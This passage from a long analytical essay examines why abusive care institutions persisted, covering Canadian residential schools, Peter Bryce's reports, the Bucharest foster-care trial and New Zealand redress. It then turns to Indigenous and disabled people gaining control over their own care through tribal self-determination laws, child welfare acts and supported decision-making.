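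The prime minister, Christopher Luxon, apologized in November 2024. Survivors and the commissioners wanted a redress system independent of the agencies responsible for the abuse. The government has since opened a single office where people can make a claim, but according to the New Zealand Government's *Single point of contact simplifies State redress for survivors* (2026), the agencies still assess the claims and decide what to offer. News Wire's *Abuse in care survivors call the state apology hollow two years on* (2026) reports that 6,654 claims were waiting in November 2026.

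In June 2026, Parliament also passed a law that creates a presumption against paying survivors who have served sentences of five years or more for serious violent or sexual offences, though an independent officer can make exceptions (New Zealand Government, *Redress System for Abuse in Care Bill passes third reading*, 2026). Ministers feared that such payments would damage public confidence. But the commissioners had found that care introduced many survivors to crime and led them to prison, so the state may now refuse to compensate some people partly because of what its care did to them.

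### The Bucharest trial

Inquiries can show that people suffered in institutions, but not how the same people would have fared elsewhere. Children who enter care are often already poorer or sicker than others. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this problem by assigning children in institutions at random to either foster care or the usual care, and it remains the only trial of its kind.

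Romania had many institutionalized children because its communist government had banned most abortion and contraception in 1966 to raise the birth rate, and encouraged parents who couldn't cope to hand their children to the state. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes an experiment in which researchers, starting in April 2001, recruited 136 children from six institutions in Bucharest, at an average age of 22 months. They excluded children with genetic syndromes, fetal alcohol syndrome or an abnormally large or small head. They drew names from a hat to assign half the children to foster families, whom the researchers had found and trained, and half to stay in ordinary institutional care. Another 72 children, who had always lived with their own families, served as a comparison. *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative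 Care* reports that each caregiver in the institutions looked after about 12 children.

At four and a half, the children assigned to stay in institutions had an average IQ of 73, compared with 81 for the foster group and 109 for children raised at home. The effect on attachment was larger. A securely attached child seeks comfort from a particular caregiver and is soothed by it. At three and a half, about 18 percent of the institutional group, 49 percent of the foster group and 65 percent of the children raised at home were securely attached.

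Children who moved earlier generally did better, and those who reached a foster family before the age of two were more likely to form a secure attachment. Among foster children tested at three and a half, those placed before 18 months scored about 94 on average, and those placed after 30 months about 80. But the researchers did not randomly assign the age of placement, and by age eight its effect on IQ was less clear. Moving early probably helps, but there is no good evidence for an exact age after which it is too late.

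The trial probably understates the benefit of leaving an institution. Researchers did not prevent children in the institutional group from leaving, and many later moved to families. By about age 12, children across the two groups had spent between 4 and 100 percent of their lives in institutions, according to *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*. *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents* notes that some foster placements also broke down. The trial therefore compares children by the care they were first assigned, not the care they received throughout childhood.

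The trial ended when the children were 54 months old, and local authorities took over the foster network, but follow-ups have continued into adulthood. The foster group was less irritable at 16, according to *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents*, and still had a higher average IQ at 18. *Psychosocial deprivation and receptive language ability* reports on a language test that 89 of the original 136 children took at nearly 19. Because a third of the children were missing, the later results are less secure than the early ones.

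Some people have objected that the researchers left half the children in institutions they believed were harmful. The reply is that Bucharest had almost no foster care, so without the trial nearly all the children would have stayed where they were. Krugman defended his work at Willowbrook in similar terms, but he infected children with a disease, while the Bucharest researchers placed half the children in foster care and made none of them worse off.

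### Neglect, abuse and group care itself

Most of the harm at Willowbrook was neglect. Even a kind attendant with three minutes for each meal could have children choking. Abuse involves someone actively harming a resident, as the psychiatrist at Lake Alice did, and it can happen in a home with plenty of money and staff. More funding is a good remedy for neglect, but to address abuse, residents need outsiders they can reach and who will believe them.

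Even without neglect or abuse, a young child in group care may lack a steady relationship with one adult, because staff work shifts and change jobs. *Helping Institutionalised Children through a Trusting Relationship* cites research that found disorganized attachment, in which a child has no consistent way of seeking comfort, in 60 percent of institutionalized children. The usual figure is 15 to 24 percent. The Bucharest trial can't show how much of this comes from group care itself, because those institutions were also badly short of staff.

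Around 1970, the psychologist Barbara Tizard studied a better test case, London nurseries where the children had toys, books and enough adults. Their intelligence developed normally, but by the age of four and a half each child had had about fifty different caregivers, and many either clung to everyone or were attached to nobody. Hiring more staff might even have brought in more strangers. But a later study of orphans aged six to twelve in five poorer countries found that those in institutions did no worse on average than those living with families. So the damage from group care is probably greatest for babies and toddlers, and it depends on what kind of family home is available instead.

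The founders of these places were often right that people needed help. Many residents of Willowbrook needed someone to feed and wash them for life, and some asylum patients were too ill or confused to look after themselves. Some children in New Zealand had no safe home to return to, and the infants in Bucharest needed someone to raise them. Carabello needed help with a physical disability, but not an institution for people with intellectual disabilities. Most of the Irish mothers needed a midwife, somewhere to live and some money. The commissioners concluded that the mothers and their children should not have been in the institutions.

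## Why did harmful institutions last when the people inside knew they were harmful?

Government inspectors in Ireland knew that babies were dying in the mother and baby homes. D. L. Clink knew that staff at Red Deer were beating children, and Michael Wilkins knew what the wards at Willowbrook were like. All of them told somebody, but Red Deer stayed open for another 24 years and Willowbrook for another 15.

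The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) helps explain why these institutions lasted. When an organization gets worse, the people it serves can leave (*exit*) or complain (*voice*). Either can alert managers to a problem and give them a reason to fix it. Complaints tend to work better when the person complaining could also leave.

But people leaving an institution only pushes it to improve if their departure harms it. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even as customers switched to trucks. The public treasury covered the losses, so managers had little reason to care. The customers who left were also the ones who would have complained the most if they had stayed.

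### When people couldn't leave

Before 1920, Canadian parents had some power to withdraw their children from a school, and they used it. The government's industrial schools on the prairies were large and mostly far from the reserves. Peter Bryce, chief medical officer at Indian Affairs, wrote in *Report on the Indian Schools of Manitoba and the North-West Territories* (1907) that their attendance had fallen from 1,018 in 1900 to 693 in 1906, while attendance at the smaller boarding schools, on or near reserves, had risen from 1,146 to 1,739. One reason he gave was that parents disliked having their children so far from home.

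The industrial schools lost grant money and free labour with every missing pupil, so they ran deficits. A business losing a third of its customers would try to find out what they wanted, but the schools overworked and underfed the children they still had, which drove more parents away.

The 1920 compulsory attendance law took most of this power away. Parents who refused risked a two-dollar fine, ten days in prison or both, and a truant officer could arrest the child without a warrant (Morrisseau, *A National Crime*, 2022).

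The Round Lake school in Saskatchewan shows the change on a small scale. Its first principal, Hugh McKay, let parents take their children home whenever they came for them. The local government agent complained that half the pupils might be missing on any given day. A new principal tightened attendance from 1922, according to The Children Remembered's *Round Lake Residential School*, a history from the United Church, which later ran the school. In 1944 the police charged a man for not sending his son.

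A school could be bad even when children were able to leave. In 1913, while the easygoing McKay ran the school, an inspector called the boys' dormitory "not fit for habitation". But a parent who disliked the conditions could at least take a child home.

### When complaints counted against the person complaining

The sociologist Erving Goffman spent a year in the mid-1950s at St. Elizabeths, a federal mental hospital in Washington with about 7,000 patients. In *Asylums* (1961) he used the term *total institution* for a place where people sleep, eat and work under one authority, cut off from wider society. Staff there see nearly everything a resident does and can treat any of it as evidence about him.

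Goffman described a loop in which staff provoke a reaction and then treat the reaction as a further symptom. If they lock a patient in a bare room, he has few ways to protest except to tear up his mattress or smear the walls, which makes him look like someone who needs to be locked up. Goffman collected no statistics and admitted that he saw the hospital from the patients' side, so his book is good evidence of how the loop works but not of how common it was.

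The best-known experiment on this point is much less reliable. In 1973 the psychologist David Rosenhan reported that eight healthy people had entered psychiatric hospitals by saying they heard voices, and that staff then interpreted their normal behaviour as illness. The journalist Susannah Cahalan investigated the study for *The Great Pretender* (2019). According to hospital records she found, Rosenhan, who was one of the eight, had described far worse symptoms than he published, including thoughts of suicide. He had also excluded a volunteer who liked the hospital he stayed in. Cahalan couldn't trace six of the eight, and suspects that Rosenhan may have invented some of them.

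School staff tended to attribute complaints to savagery rather than illness. In 1896 McKay said that some bands near Round Lake kept their children at home because they were "attached to their old ways". J. P. Mackey, the long-time principal of the Shubenacadie school in Nova Scotia, thought that Indigenous people were natural liars, so he probably would not have believed what parents told him.

Still, children complain about good schools too, so it can be reasonable to discount a complaint. The difficulty is deciding by how much. In an example with invented numbers, a benefactor is 80 percent sure that a school helps its pupils. She thinks a family has a 30 percent chance of complaining if the school helps and a 90 percent chance if it harms. Before any complaint, there is a 24 percent chance that the school helps and the family will complain (0.8 × 0.3), and an 18 percent chance that it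 harms and the family will complain (0.2 × 0.9). If the family does complain, her confidence that the school helps should fall to 24 / (24 + 18), or 57 percent.

If she thinks instead that these families would complain just as much about any school, the complaint is no evidence either way, and she stays at 80 percent. Or she may think that a school that really is changing people will upset them more, so complaints are more likely when the school works (90 percent) than when it doesn't (60 percent). In that case a complaint raises her confidence to 86 percent. The table also shows what her confidence should be after three separate complaints, and after a family that could have complained doesn't.

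| Chance of complaint if the school helps | Chance if it harms | Confidence after one complaint | After three complaints | After one silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 57% | 13% | 97% |
| 60% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 60% | 86% | 93% | 50% |

Under the assumptions in the bottom row, the more families protest, the surer she becomes. But if complaints are a good sign, silence must be a bad one, and it should lower her confidence to 50 percent. The agents of the civilizing mission counted both acceptance and refusal in their own favour, which is impossible with any consistent set of probabilities.

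Even deaths might not correct her. Indian Affairs officials often explained them as part of the price of becoming civilized.

### Who paid, and what managers counted

At first, the Canadian government paid all the bills of its industrial schools. In 1892 it decided that they cost too much and switched to a fixed sum per pupil. It hoped this would create "a forced system of economy", in the words of the order, which Bryce reprinted. The school at High River, Alberta, had been costing $185.55 a year for each child, and the new grant was $130. A principal now did best financially by filling every authorized place and spending less on each child.

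The same order barred schools from charging parents. Poor families needed that rule, but it also meant that parents, who cared most about the pupils, had no fees to withhold.

Officials in Ottawa knew how many pupils each school had, because they funded the schools per pupil. They knew much less about how the pupils were doing. When Bryce asked principals what condition children had been in on arrival, they either wrote "good" or didn't answer. The department had no formal policy on reporting and investigating pupils' deaths until 1935. Church missions had their own measures of success, such as baptisms, which made Santa Cruz look like a growing community.

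### What happened to critics

In 1897 a headman of the White Bear Reserve, known in English as Tom, lost his position for opposing residential schools. He had asked for a school on the reserve instead, pointing out that many of the children sent away had died.

Staff could also be punished for complaining. In 1929 Lucy Affleck, a teacher at Round Lake, wrote to the United Church's superintendent of Indian missions that the pupils were often cold and badly fed, the pigs got the milk, and nine children in ten had tuberculosis. She also accused the principal, R. J. Ross, and his wife of pocketing the salaries for posts they had left empty. Ross dismissed her. According to an account held by the Six Nations Public Library, he told her that the church demanded the removal of anyone "disloyal to the staff", and that she could take the morning or the afternoon train.

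Affleck then wrote to the government that almost everything at Round Lake had two sides, one for the reports and the inspectors, and another "that exists from day to day". Officials agreed that Ross was a poor manager but only urged him to hire more and better staff. The next year the Indian commissioner wanted to close the school, but the church refused to close it or replace Ross.

Ross was still there in January 1935, when three boys ran away and nobody from the school went to look for them. Percy Ochapowace, who was 13, froze to death, and a search party his family organized found his body four days later. His father hired a lawyer to ask for a public inquest, but the government refused.

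### Peter Bryce

Bryce was about as well placed as a critic could be. He had run Ontario's public health board for 22 years and had been president of the American Public Health Association before the federal government hired him in 1904. In the spring of 1907, on the minister's instructions, he inspected the buildings of 35 prairie schools and left each principal a list of questions about the health of past and present pupils.

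Fifteen schools had answered by the time he wrote his report. They had been open for 14 years on average and accounted for 1,537 pupils, of whom 7 percent were sick and 24 percent were dead.

This figure is the share of pupils who had died at any time between entering school and 1907, including those who died at home after leaving. People sometimes misread it as a yearly death rate. If the average pupil had entered seven years earlier, which is only a guess, the yearly rate would be a little under 4 percent, which would still be appalling. The true share at these schools may have been higher, because several principals had lost track of former pupils. Nobody knows what the other 20 schools would have reported.

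The worst return came from File Hills in Saskatchewan. Of 31 pupils who had left since the school opened in 1889, nine were in good health. Bryce's table lists 21 as dead, or 69 percent, though the cases he describes add up to 22. He later gave the figure as 75 percent. Every death there with a known cause was from tuberculosis. The numbers are small, but he thought File Hills was probably no worse than many other schools.

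Bryce explained that staff sealed the dormitories with double windows for at least seven months of the year to save fuel, and that children, some with active tuberculosis, spent ten hours a night in them. He wrote that he was "often surprised that the results were not even worse".

The department sent the report to principals and its own staff. Journalists obtained it, and Ottawa's *Evening Citizen* put it on the front page. According to the Dictionary of Canadian Biography's *Bryce, Peter Henderson*, some officials didn't mind the bad publicity, because they already wanted to shut the expensive industrial schools. Many principals were offended, and one said that Bryce "shouldn't expect palaces for children". The department never published his recommendations, which included taking full control of the schools and their costs.

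In 1909 Bryce and another doctor, J. D. Lafferty, examined 243 children at eight schools in Alberta. They found tuberculosis at every age and in every child waiting to be admitted, and concluded that children mostly caught it at home. Officials could fairly cite this to anyone who blamed the schools alone, but it did not justify keeping infected children in dormitories without fresh air. FNESC's *Indian Residential Schools & Reconciliation* (2015), a teaching guide from a First Nations education committee in British Columbia, says that the department sent the doctors' report to medical, school and church officials for comment, and then did very little.

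Duncan Campbell Scott, then in charge of education at Indian Affairs, called Bryce's proposals scientific but "quite inapplicable to the system under which these schools are conducted". He did make some changes. From 1910, new contracts gave schools more money per pupil, set standards for diet and ventilation, and required a medical check before admission where practicable. Conditions improved for a while, until inflation cancelled out the increase. Some officials and Protestant church leaders wanted to go further and replace the schools with day schools, but the minister wouldn't act unless all the churches agreed, and the Catholics didn't.

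Bryce (1922) gave his own account in *The Story of a National Crime*. He had hoped to have his findings discussed at a national tuberculosis meeting in 1910. The association's president, George Adami, said he kept them off the agenda only because Scott promised that the department would act. Nine months later Bryce had heard nothing. Scott became head of the department in 1913. In June 1914 he declined Bryce's offer of another annual report on the grounds that Bryce hadn't belonged to the department since 1908, although Bryce had written five annual reports for it since then.

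In 1918 Bryce asked for the latest figures on deaths by age and cause. The department employed 287 medical officers at the time, but its secretary replied that it now had only the total births and deaths from each agency and had never noted causes of death in its reports.

The government pensioned Bryce off in 1921, and he published his pamphlet the following year. He pointed out that the government budgeted $10,000 a year to control tuberculosis among 105,000 Indigenous people, while the city of Ottawa, with about as many residents, spent over $33,000 on its tuberculosis patients. Members of Parliament brought copies to a debate, and the minister admitted that the government had not looked after Indigenous people as it should. But the schools hardly changed until 1946. Bryce was openly bitter that he hadn't been chosen to run the new Department of Health, which made him easier to dismiss.

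Bryce objected that the schools were killing children, but he accepted the aim of remaking them. His 1907 report credited missionaries with saving Indigenous people from remaining "savages". He wanted more boarding schools, nearer the reserves, under a board of trustees from the churches with no seat for parents. If the department had adopted everything he proposed, many more children would probably have lived, but their parents would still have had no say.

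### The Meriam Report

The United States had its own version of Bryce's report in 1928. Hubert Work, the Secretary of the Interior, had asked a private research institute to examine all federal Indian policy. Lewis Meriam led the team, which included Henry Roe Cloud, a Ho-Chunk educator who had been to boarding school himself. They criticized the hunger, poor care and heavy pupil labor in the schools, and argued that children should grow up with their families where possible.

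Meriam's team had advantages that Bryce lacked. They didn't work for the Indian Office, so its managers couldn't cut off their data or tell them they had never belonged to the department. The institute published everything, including the recommendations. Critics of federal policy were already well organized and could use the findings straight away.

The results were also somewhat better. Congress voted more money for pupils' food and clothing. The man who had written the chapter on education took charge of the government's Indian schools in 1930, and over the next decade the government closed some boarding schools and opened many day schools. But plenty of boarding schools stayed open, and in 1969 a Senate inquiry again condemned the education that Native American children were getting.

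### What finally changed

In Canada, cost probably did more than exposure of the harm to empty the residential schools. In 1945, 42 percent of First Nations children of school age had no school to go to, and the department concluded that boarding them all would be far too expensive. It built day schools, which parents had been asking for since the 1890s, and after 1951 it also paid provinces to take First Nations pupils into public schools. By 1960, slightly more First Nations pupils were in public schools than in residential ones.

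Survivors' organizations and lawsuits came after most of the schools had closed, so they mainly brought redress. In 1987 Nora Bernard, a former Shubenacadie pupil, began interviewing other survivors in her kitchen in Nova Scotia, and later founded an association for them. In October 1990 Phil Fontaine, the leader of Manitoba's chiefs, spoke on national television about the abuse he had suffered at school. By 2005 former pupils had filed an estimated 18,000 lawsuits. In 2004 an Ontario court allowed a class action to go ahead, and within months the government agreed to negotiate the settlement that later paid for the Truth and Reconciliation Commission.

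Fontaine's interview had consequences that the 1907 newspaper stories didn't, largely because survivors could follow it up. From 1927 to 1951 it was a crime in Canada to raise money for First Nations' legal claims without the government's permission, and most First Nations people couldn't vote in federal elections until 1960. Similarly, Senator Kennedy's 1965 visit to Willowbrook drew attention but changed little, while the 1972 television pictures came when parents were organized and ready to sue.

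### Did officials simply not care?

Explanations based on incentives and misread complaints may be too kind to officials, who perhaps knew what was happening and didn't care enough to stop it. Cindy Blackstock, who heads a First Nations children's charity, told Morrisseau that Canadian governments "have frequently known better and chosen not to do better".

The evidence about the men at the top strongly supports her view. Scott wrote, in a history published in 1914, that about half the children who passed through the early schools had not lived to benefit from their education. Six years later he asked Parliament for the power to force children to attend. The historian John Milloy, whose research brought Bryce's pamphlet back to public attention in the 1990s, told CTV News that Scott and others thought the reforms too expensive (*This doctor tried to raise alarms about residential schools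 100 years ago*). Misunderstanding can't explain what happened at Kuper Island in 1939 either. After officials found that allegations of sexual abuse there had merit, the local Indian Affairs official advised the suspects to leave the province, which spared them prosecution.

The people who worked in the schools don't seem to have been indifferent. Bryce found that teachers, and sometimes doctors, played down the danger of infection while living in the same buildings as the sick children. Several missionaries buried their own children at the schools. Misreading the evidence explains their conduct better than it explains Scott's.

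Indifference also needs explaining, because officials elsewhere couldn't get away with it. Bryce noted that Hamilton, Ontario, cut its tuberculosis death rate by nearly 75 percent between 1904 and 1917, before there was any drug for the disease. Hamilton's councillors may have been no kinder than Scott, but they needed the families' votes, as Plunkitt did in New York.

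## How did recipients gain control over their own care?

Hamilton's families could vote their councillors out, but most Indigenous parents and asylum patients had no comparable power. From the 1960s, many of them campaigned less for kinder officials than for *self-determination*, the right and practical power of a people or person to decide their own affairs, including the care they receive. The laws they won vary widely in how much power they transfer. Some let recipients run a whole service, while others only require officials to ask them before acting.

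### Running the services

In November 1969 Native American activists occupied Alcatraz, the island where the government had once held the Hopi leaders who refused to send children to school. During the nineteen months they stayed, President Richard Nixon asked Congress to let tribes take over the federal programmes that served them. A few communities had already started doing so. An elected Navajo board had been running a school at Rough Rock, Arizona, since 1966.

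One declared aim of the U.S. *Indian Self-Determination and Education Assistance Act* of 1975 was to support "the right of Indian citizens to control their own educational activities". The Congressional Research Service's *Tribal Self-Determination Authorities* (2025) describes the process. A tribe that wants to run its own clinic or police force, for example, sends the federal agency a proposal. If the proposal meets the law's criteria, the agency must sign a contract within 90 days. The agency then gives the tribe the money it would have spent on the service, plus reasonable administrative costs. A tribe can also leave the service to the agency, or take it over and later return it.

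Tribes with three years of clean audits can apply for a looser agreement, called a compact, which lets them redesign programmes and move money between them without asking permission. By March 2024, 526 of the 574 federally recognized tribes had contracts with the Interior Department, and tribes were managing more than 60 percent of the Indian Health Service's budget.

The federal government can take a service back if the tribe endangers people's health or safety, or grossly mismanages the money. It also sets the budget. A tribe gets what the agency would have spent, so an underfunded clinic stays underfunded when the tribe takes it over. For years Congress also capped what it paid towards administration, so tribes had to find the rest, sometimes by cutting the services they had just taken over. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed these costs in full. In the 2016 budget,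 Congress created an account with no fixed limit to pay them.

### Deciding where children live

Surveys by the Association on American Indian Affairs in 1969 and 1974 found that roughly a quarter to a third of Native American children were living apart from their families, in foster homes, adoptive homes or institutions. The Indian Child Welfare Act of 1978 gave parents and tribes several ways to prevent such separations, as the U.S. Supreme Court described in *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023).

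Anyone who asks a state court to put a Native American child in foster care against the parents' wishes must notify the parents and the tribe, and either may join the case. The court needs evidence of "active efforts" to keep the family together, and expert testimony that the child is likely to suffer serious harm at home. If the child has to move, relatives, other members of the tribe and other Native American families take priority over unrelated outsiders, unless the court finds good cause to decide otherwise.

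A tribe can sometimes enforce these preferences against the wishes of both birth parents, and a birth mother was among those who asked the Court to strike down the law. So the act gives control to recipients if the recipient is the tribe, but a mother who wants an outside family to adopt her child may just be overruled by a different authority. Supporters of the law reply that a people can't continue without its children. That is a good argument for keeping a child within the tribe, but a weaker one for preferring a Native American family from an unrelated tribe, and the appeals court judges divided evenly over that part of the law.

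The Supreme Court upheld the act by seven votes to two. It rejected claims that Congress lacked the power to pass the act and that the act unlawfully conscripted state officials. But it did not decide whether the preferences discriminate by race, because it found that no party had standing to raise the question.

On October 5, 2026, the Court declined to hear another challenge, this one over twins from the Red Lake Nation in Minnesota. Their former foster parents wanted to join the case to stop a placement with relatives. Pieklo (2026), writing for the Native American Rights Fund, which represented the children's mother, reports in *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to Indian Child Welfare Act* that the mother, the tribe, the state and the county all wanted the twins to live with their grandmother. ICT's *U.S. Supreme Court is asked again to overturn ICWA as unconstitutional* quotes the other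 side, who said that children of any other background would probably have stayed with the foster parents. Declining to hear a case isn't a ruling on its merits, so the question about race is still open.

The Government of Canada's *An Act respecting First Nations, Inuit and Métis children, youth and families* (2019) goes further in principle by recognizing that Indigenous peoples have an inherent right of self-government, including the right to make their own child welfare laws. A community gives notice and may ask the federal and provincial governments for an agreement on funding and emergency services. If a year of reasonable efforts produces no agreement, the community's law still gains the force of federal law. The act also forbids taking a child solely because the family is poor or badly housed.

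Quebec challenged the act, but the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously upheld it in *Reference re An Act respecting First Nations, Inuit and Métis children* (2024) and confirmed that these Indigenous laws override conflicting provincial ones. Progress since then has been slow. Indigenous Services Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026) lists 64 requests for agreements by January 2026 but only 15 signed agreements. Quebec's first agreement came in July 2026, with the Innu of Uashat mak Mani-utenam, according to The Eastern Door's *Historic child and family services agreement signed*. A community can pass its own law without an agreement, but it may then have no settled funding to carry it out.

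### Consent without a veto

In 2007 the UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples by 144 votes to 4. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, but all four have since endorsed it. The Assembly proclaimed it as "a standard of achievement", so it doesn't bind countries as a treaty would.

The declaration relies heavily on *free, prior and informed consent*, which means people agree without pressure, before anything happens, and knowing what they are agreeing to. Few of the people baptized at the California missions can have given this kind of consent. Article 10 forbids relocating Indigenous peoples without such consent. Other articles only require states to consult Indigenous peoples in good faith "in order to obtain" consent before passing laws or approving projects that affect them.

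Canada passed a law in 2021 to put the declaration into effect. According to Fasken's *The Federal Court Finds That FPIC Is Not a Veto* (2025), the country's Federal Court gave the fullest analysis so far in a case about a nuclear waste disposal site near the Ottawa River, to which the Kebaowek First Nation had objected. The court quashed the regulator's decision, but described consent as a "right to a robust process" and not a veto. Torys (2026), another law firm, quotes the judge as requiring deep consultation and negotiations "geared toward a mutually accepted arrangement".

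If the government has to ask people about a project but may then overrule them, they can delay it and bargain over it but can't refuse it. The First Nation did get the decision quashed, and there is a case for not giving objectors a veto, since a project may matter to many other people.

### What happened when tribes took over

According to the insult account of paternalism, these powers are worth having even if nobody ends up richer or healthier. According to the error account, people who run their own services should also get better results. Nobody has assigned self-government at random, so the evidence for better results comes from comparing communities with more control to those with less.

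The Bureau of Indian Affairs used to manage the timber on most reservations, and the 1975 act let tribes take over some or all of the work. In *Bureaucrats and Indians* (1994), Matthew Krepps and Richard Caves studied 75 tribes with timber and found that as forestry jobs moved from the bureau to the tribe, workers produced more and the timber sold for better prices. They argue that this happened because a federal forester earns the same salary whether or not the timber sells well, while the tribe owns the trees. But tribes chose whether to take over, and those that expected to do well may have been the most eager. Harvests and prices also don't measure everything a tribe might want from a forest.

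Stephen Cornell and Joseph Kalt, who founded a long-running Harvard research project on tribal economies, said in 2010 that after two decades of case studies they couldn't find a single example of sustained economic growth on a reservation where someone other than the tribe made the main decisions. Census figures fit this fairly well. In the 1990s, income per head rose about 21 percent after inflation on reservations without casinos, compared with 11 percent for the United States as a whole. But these reservations started from a very low base, and many self-governing tribes stayed poor.

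Cornell and Kalt attribute the failures to a poor fit between a government and the people it governs. *Where's the Glue?* (2000) compares the White Mountain Apache with the Oglala Lakota of Pine Ridge. Both tribes had constitutions from the 1930s that followed a model the federal government favoured and concentrated power at the top. The Apache, who had a tradition of strong single leaders, did relatively well. The Lakota had traditionally dispersed power, and many of them never accepted the new government as legitimate. The explanation is plausible, but it is easy to find a mismatch after a government has failed.

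Christian Dippel's *Forced Coexistence and Economic Development* (2014) supports their general point with a better research design. In the nineteenth century the US government put several independent bands on some reservations and only one on others. Dippel found that the mixed reservations are about 30 percent poorer today, even when he compared reservations of the same tribe. Much of the gap seems to come from political conflict within tribal governments. When tribes gained self-government, some had to practise it within groupings that the US government had chosen.

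The best-known health study is Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde's *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (1998). They looked at suicides among young people in nearly 200 First Nations communities in British Columbia over five years, and checked each community for six signs of control over its own affairs:

- steps to secure title to its land;
- a measure of self-government;
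- control of its schools;
- control of its health services;
- control of its police and fire services;
- buildings for cultural activities.

Communities with none of these had 137.5 youth suicides a year per 100,000 young people, while those with all six had no youth suicides.

These communities are small, so chance plays a large part. Villages with 100 young people, each facing a very high yearly suicide risk of 100 in 100,000, would average half a suicide in five years, and about 61 percent of them would have none by chance. The absence of suicides in one village is therefore very weak evidence. The steady fall in the rate as the number of signs rises is stronger evidence, and Chandler and Lalonde found a similar pattern when they added later years. But the causation could run the other way, because a community with less despair may find it easier to win a land claim or run a clinic.

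Clinics that the federal government runs for tribes have to report certain clinical measures, but tribally run clinics can choose not to. The Congressional Research Service notes that some observers think the tribally run clinics are doing better, and that gaps in the data make this hard to check. Many tribes regard federal reporting as a burden and say they answer to their own voters.

### Who speaks for a community

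A government that answers to voters doesn't help people whom the community won't count as members. Julia Martinez belonged to Santa Clara Pueblo, a tribe in New Mexico, and had married a Navajo man. A rule the Pueblo adopted in 1939 allowed membership for the children of men who married outsiders, but not for the children of women who did. Martinez's children had grown up at the Pueblo, but they couldn't vote there, and they had no right to inherit her home or even to stay if she died.

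Martinez sued under a 1968 law that requires tribal governments to give people equal protection. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal courts had no power to hear her claim, because Congress had let people enforce that law in federal court only if a tribe was holding them in custody. The Court reasoned that deciding who belongs is central to a tribe's existence as a separate people, and that outside judges might do serious damage by interfering. The Pueblo changed the membership rule itself after a vote of its members in 2012, 34 years after Martinez lost her case.

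Canada's 2019 act instead applies the country's constitutional charter of rights to Indigenous governments when they run child welfare, so someone in Martinez's position could go to court. This protects individuals by giving outsiders the last word again. But outsiders don't necessarily treat women better. Until 1985, Canada's Indian Act took away a woman's legal status as an Indian if she married a man without that status, while a man who married a woman without it kept his.

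### How far control had moved in Canada by 2026

The National Council for Reconciliation, an independent body requested by Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, published its first report in July 2026. According to Walker, who covered it for Windspeaker, the council called this the most active period of federal work since 2015 but found little structural change. By late 2024 Indigenous communities had 19 child welfare laws in force and 11 agreements with governments, and another 26 sets of talks were under way. Indigenous children are still vastly overrepresented in care. In the 2021 census they made up less than 8 percent of children under 15 but more than half of those in foster care. The council couldn't tell whether fewer Indigenous children were entering care, because the data are too fragmented.

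Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *Ten Years of Reconciliation and the Path Ahead* is more positive, describing more than 85 percent of the federal recommendations from 2015 as complete or well under way. The council found that officials had counted some as complete because a law or procedure had changed, even though the underlying problem remained. The government prefers to report activities and spending, much as the missions reported baptisms. The council wants it to report results that Indigenous peoples have chosen, such as shifts in power and the revival of languages.

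Temporary funding is the other weak point. The department that handles relations with Indigenous peoples told the council that 82 percent of its funding is temporary and that 60 percent will expire by 2028. A community that builds a children's service on a temporary grant may have to close it when the grant ends.

Badly designed funding has already done harm in Canada. First Nations agencies have run many child welfare services on reserves since the 1980s, but under provincial law and with federal money. The federal formula covered the cost of keeping a child in care more fully than the cost of helping the family keep the child, so even an agency that wanted to keep families together had more money for separating them. This incentive was much like the one that the per-pupil grant gave school principals in 1892, even though communities now ran the services. In 2016 the Canadian Human Rights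 Tribunal found that the underfunding was racial discrimination, and it has issued a long series of orders since, which ILR Today summarizes.

### Support instead of a guardian

Disabled people fought individually for control over their care. Polio paralysed Ed Roberts from the neck down at 14, and he slept in an iron lung. A California state counsellor refused to fund his studies, believing he would never be able to work. Roberts got the decision reversed, and in 1962 he entered the University of California at Berkeley, which housed him in the campus hospital. In 1972 he and other disabled people set up the Center for Independent Living, which they ran themselves. In 1975 he became head of the state department that had refused to fund his studies.

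The movement used "independent" to mean being in charge, not managing alone. A man who needs someone to dress him can still choose that person, decide when they come, and fire them.

This is harder to apply when a disability affects someone's ability to decide. Courts have traditionally appointed a guardian, who may choose where the person lives and which treatment they have. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, says that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and that states must give them the support they need to use it. Under *supported decision-making*, the disabled person chooses people they trust to explain the options, talk through the consequences and help communicate the decision, but still makes the decision themselves.

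Jenny Hatch, a woman with Down syndrome in Virginia, worked in a thrift shop and wanted to live with its owners, who were her friends. Her mother and stepfather sought guardianship of her, and for about a year she had to live in group homes, away from her job. In 2013 a judge let her go back to her friends. He made them her guardians for one year only and told them to help her learn to make her own decisions with support.

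The UN committee that monitors the convention said in 2014 that states must abolish guardianship. It said that if nobody can establish what a person wants, others should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, not on their own view of the person's interests. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues, in *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights* (2015), objected that this would leave some very ill people without treatment. The committee's rule is also hard to apply to a man who tries to give away his house during a manic episode. Defenders of the committee can say that his will includes what he has valued for the past thirty years, which would justify stopping him. Critics would answer that someone else would then be making the decision, even if the law no longer calls this guardianship.

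They are probably right about extreme cases, but the committee's rule still changes the question that the person deciding must answer. A guardian who must work out what this particular man cares about will often decide differently from one who asks what is good for people like him.

There is little evidence on how well supported decision-making works. A 2013 review by Nina Kohn and colleagues found almost no data on whether supporters help people decide or quietly make the decisions themselves. Several countries, including Peru and Colombia, have since replaced most adult guardianship with forms of support. The United States has signed but not ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, though many states now recognize supported decision-making in law.

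### Leaving the institutions

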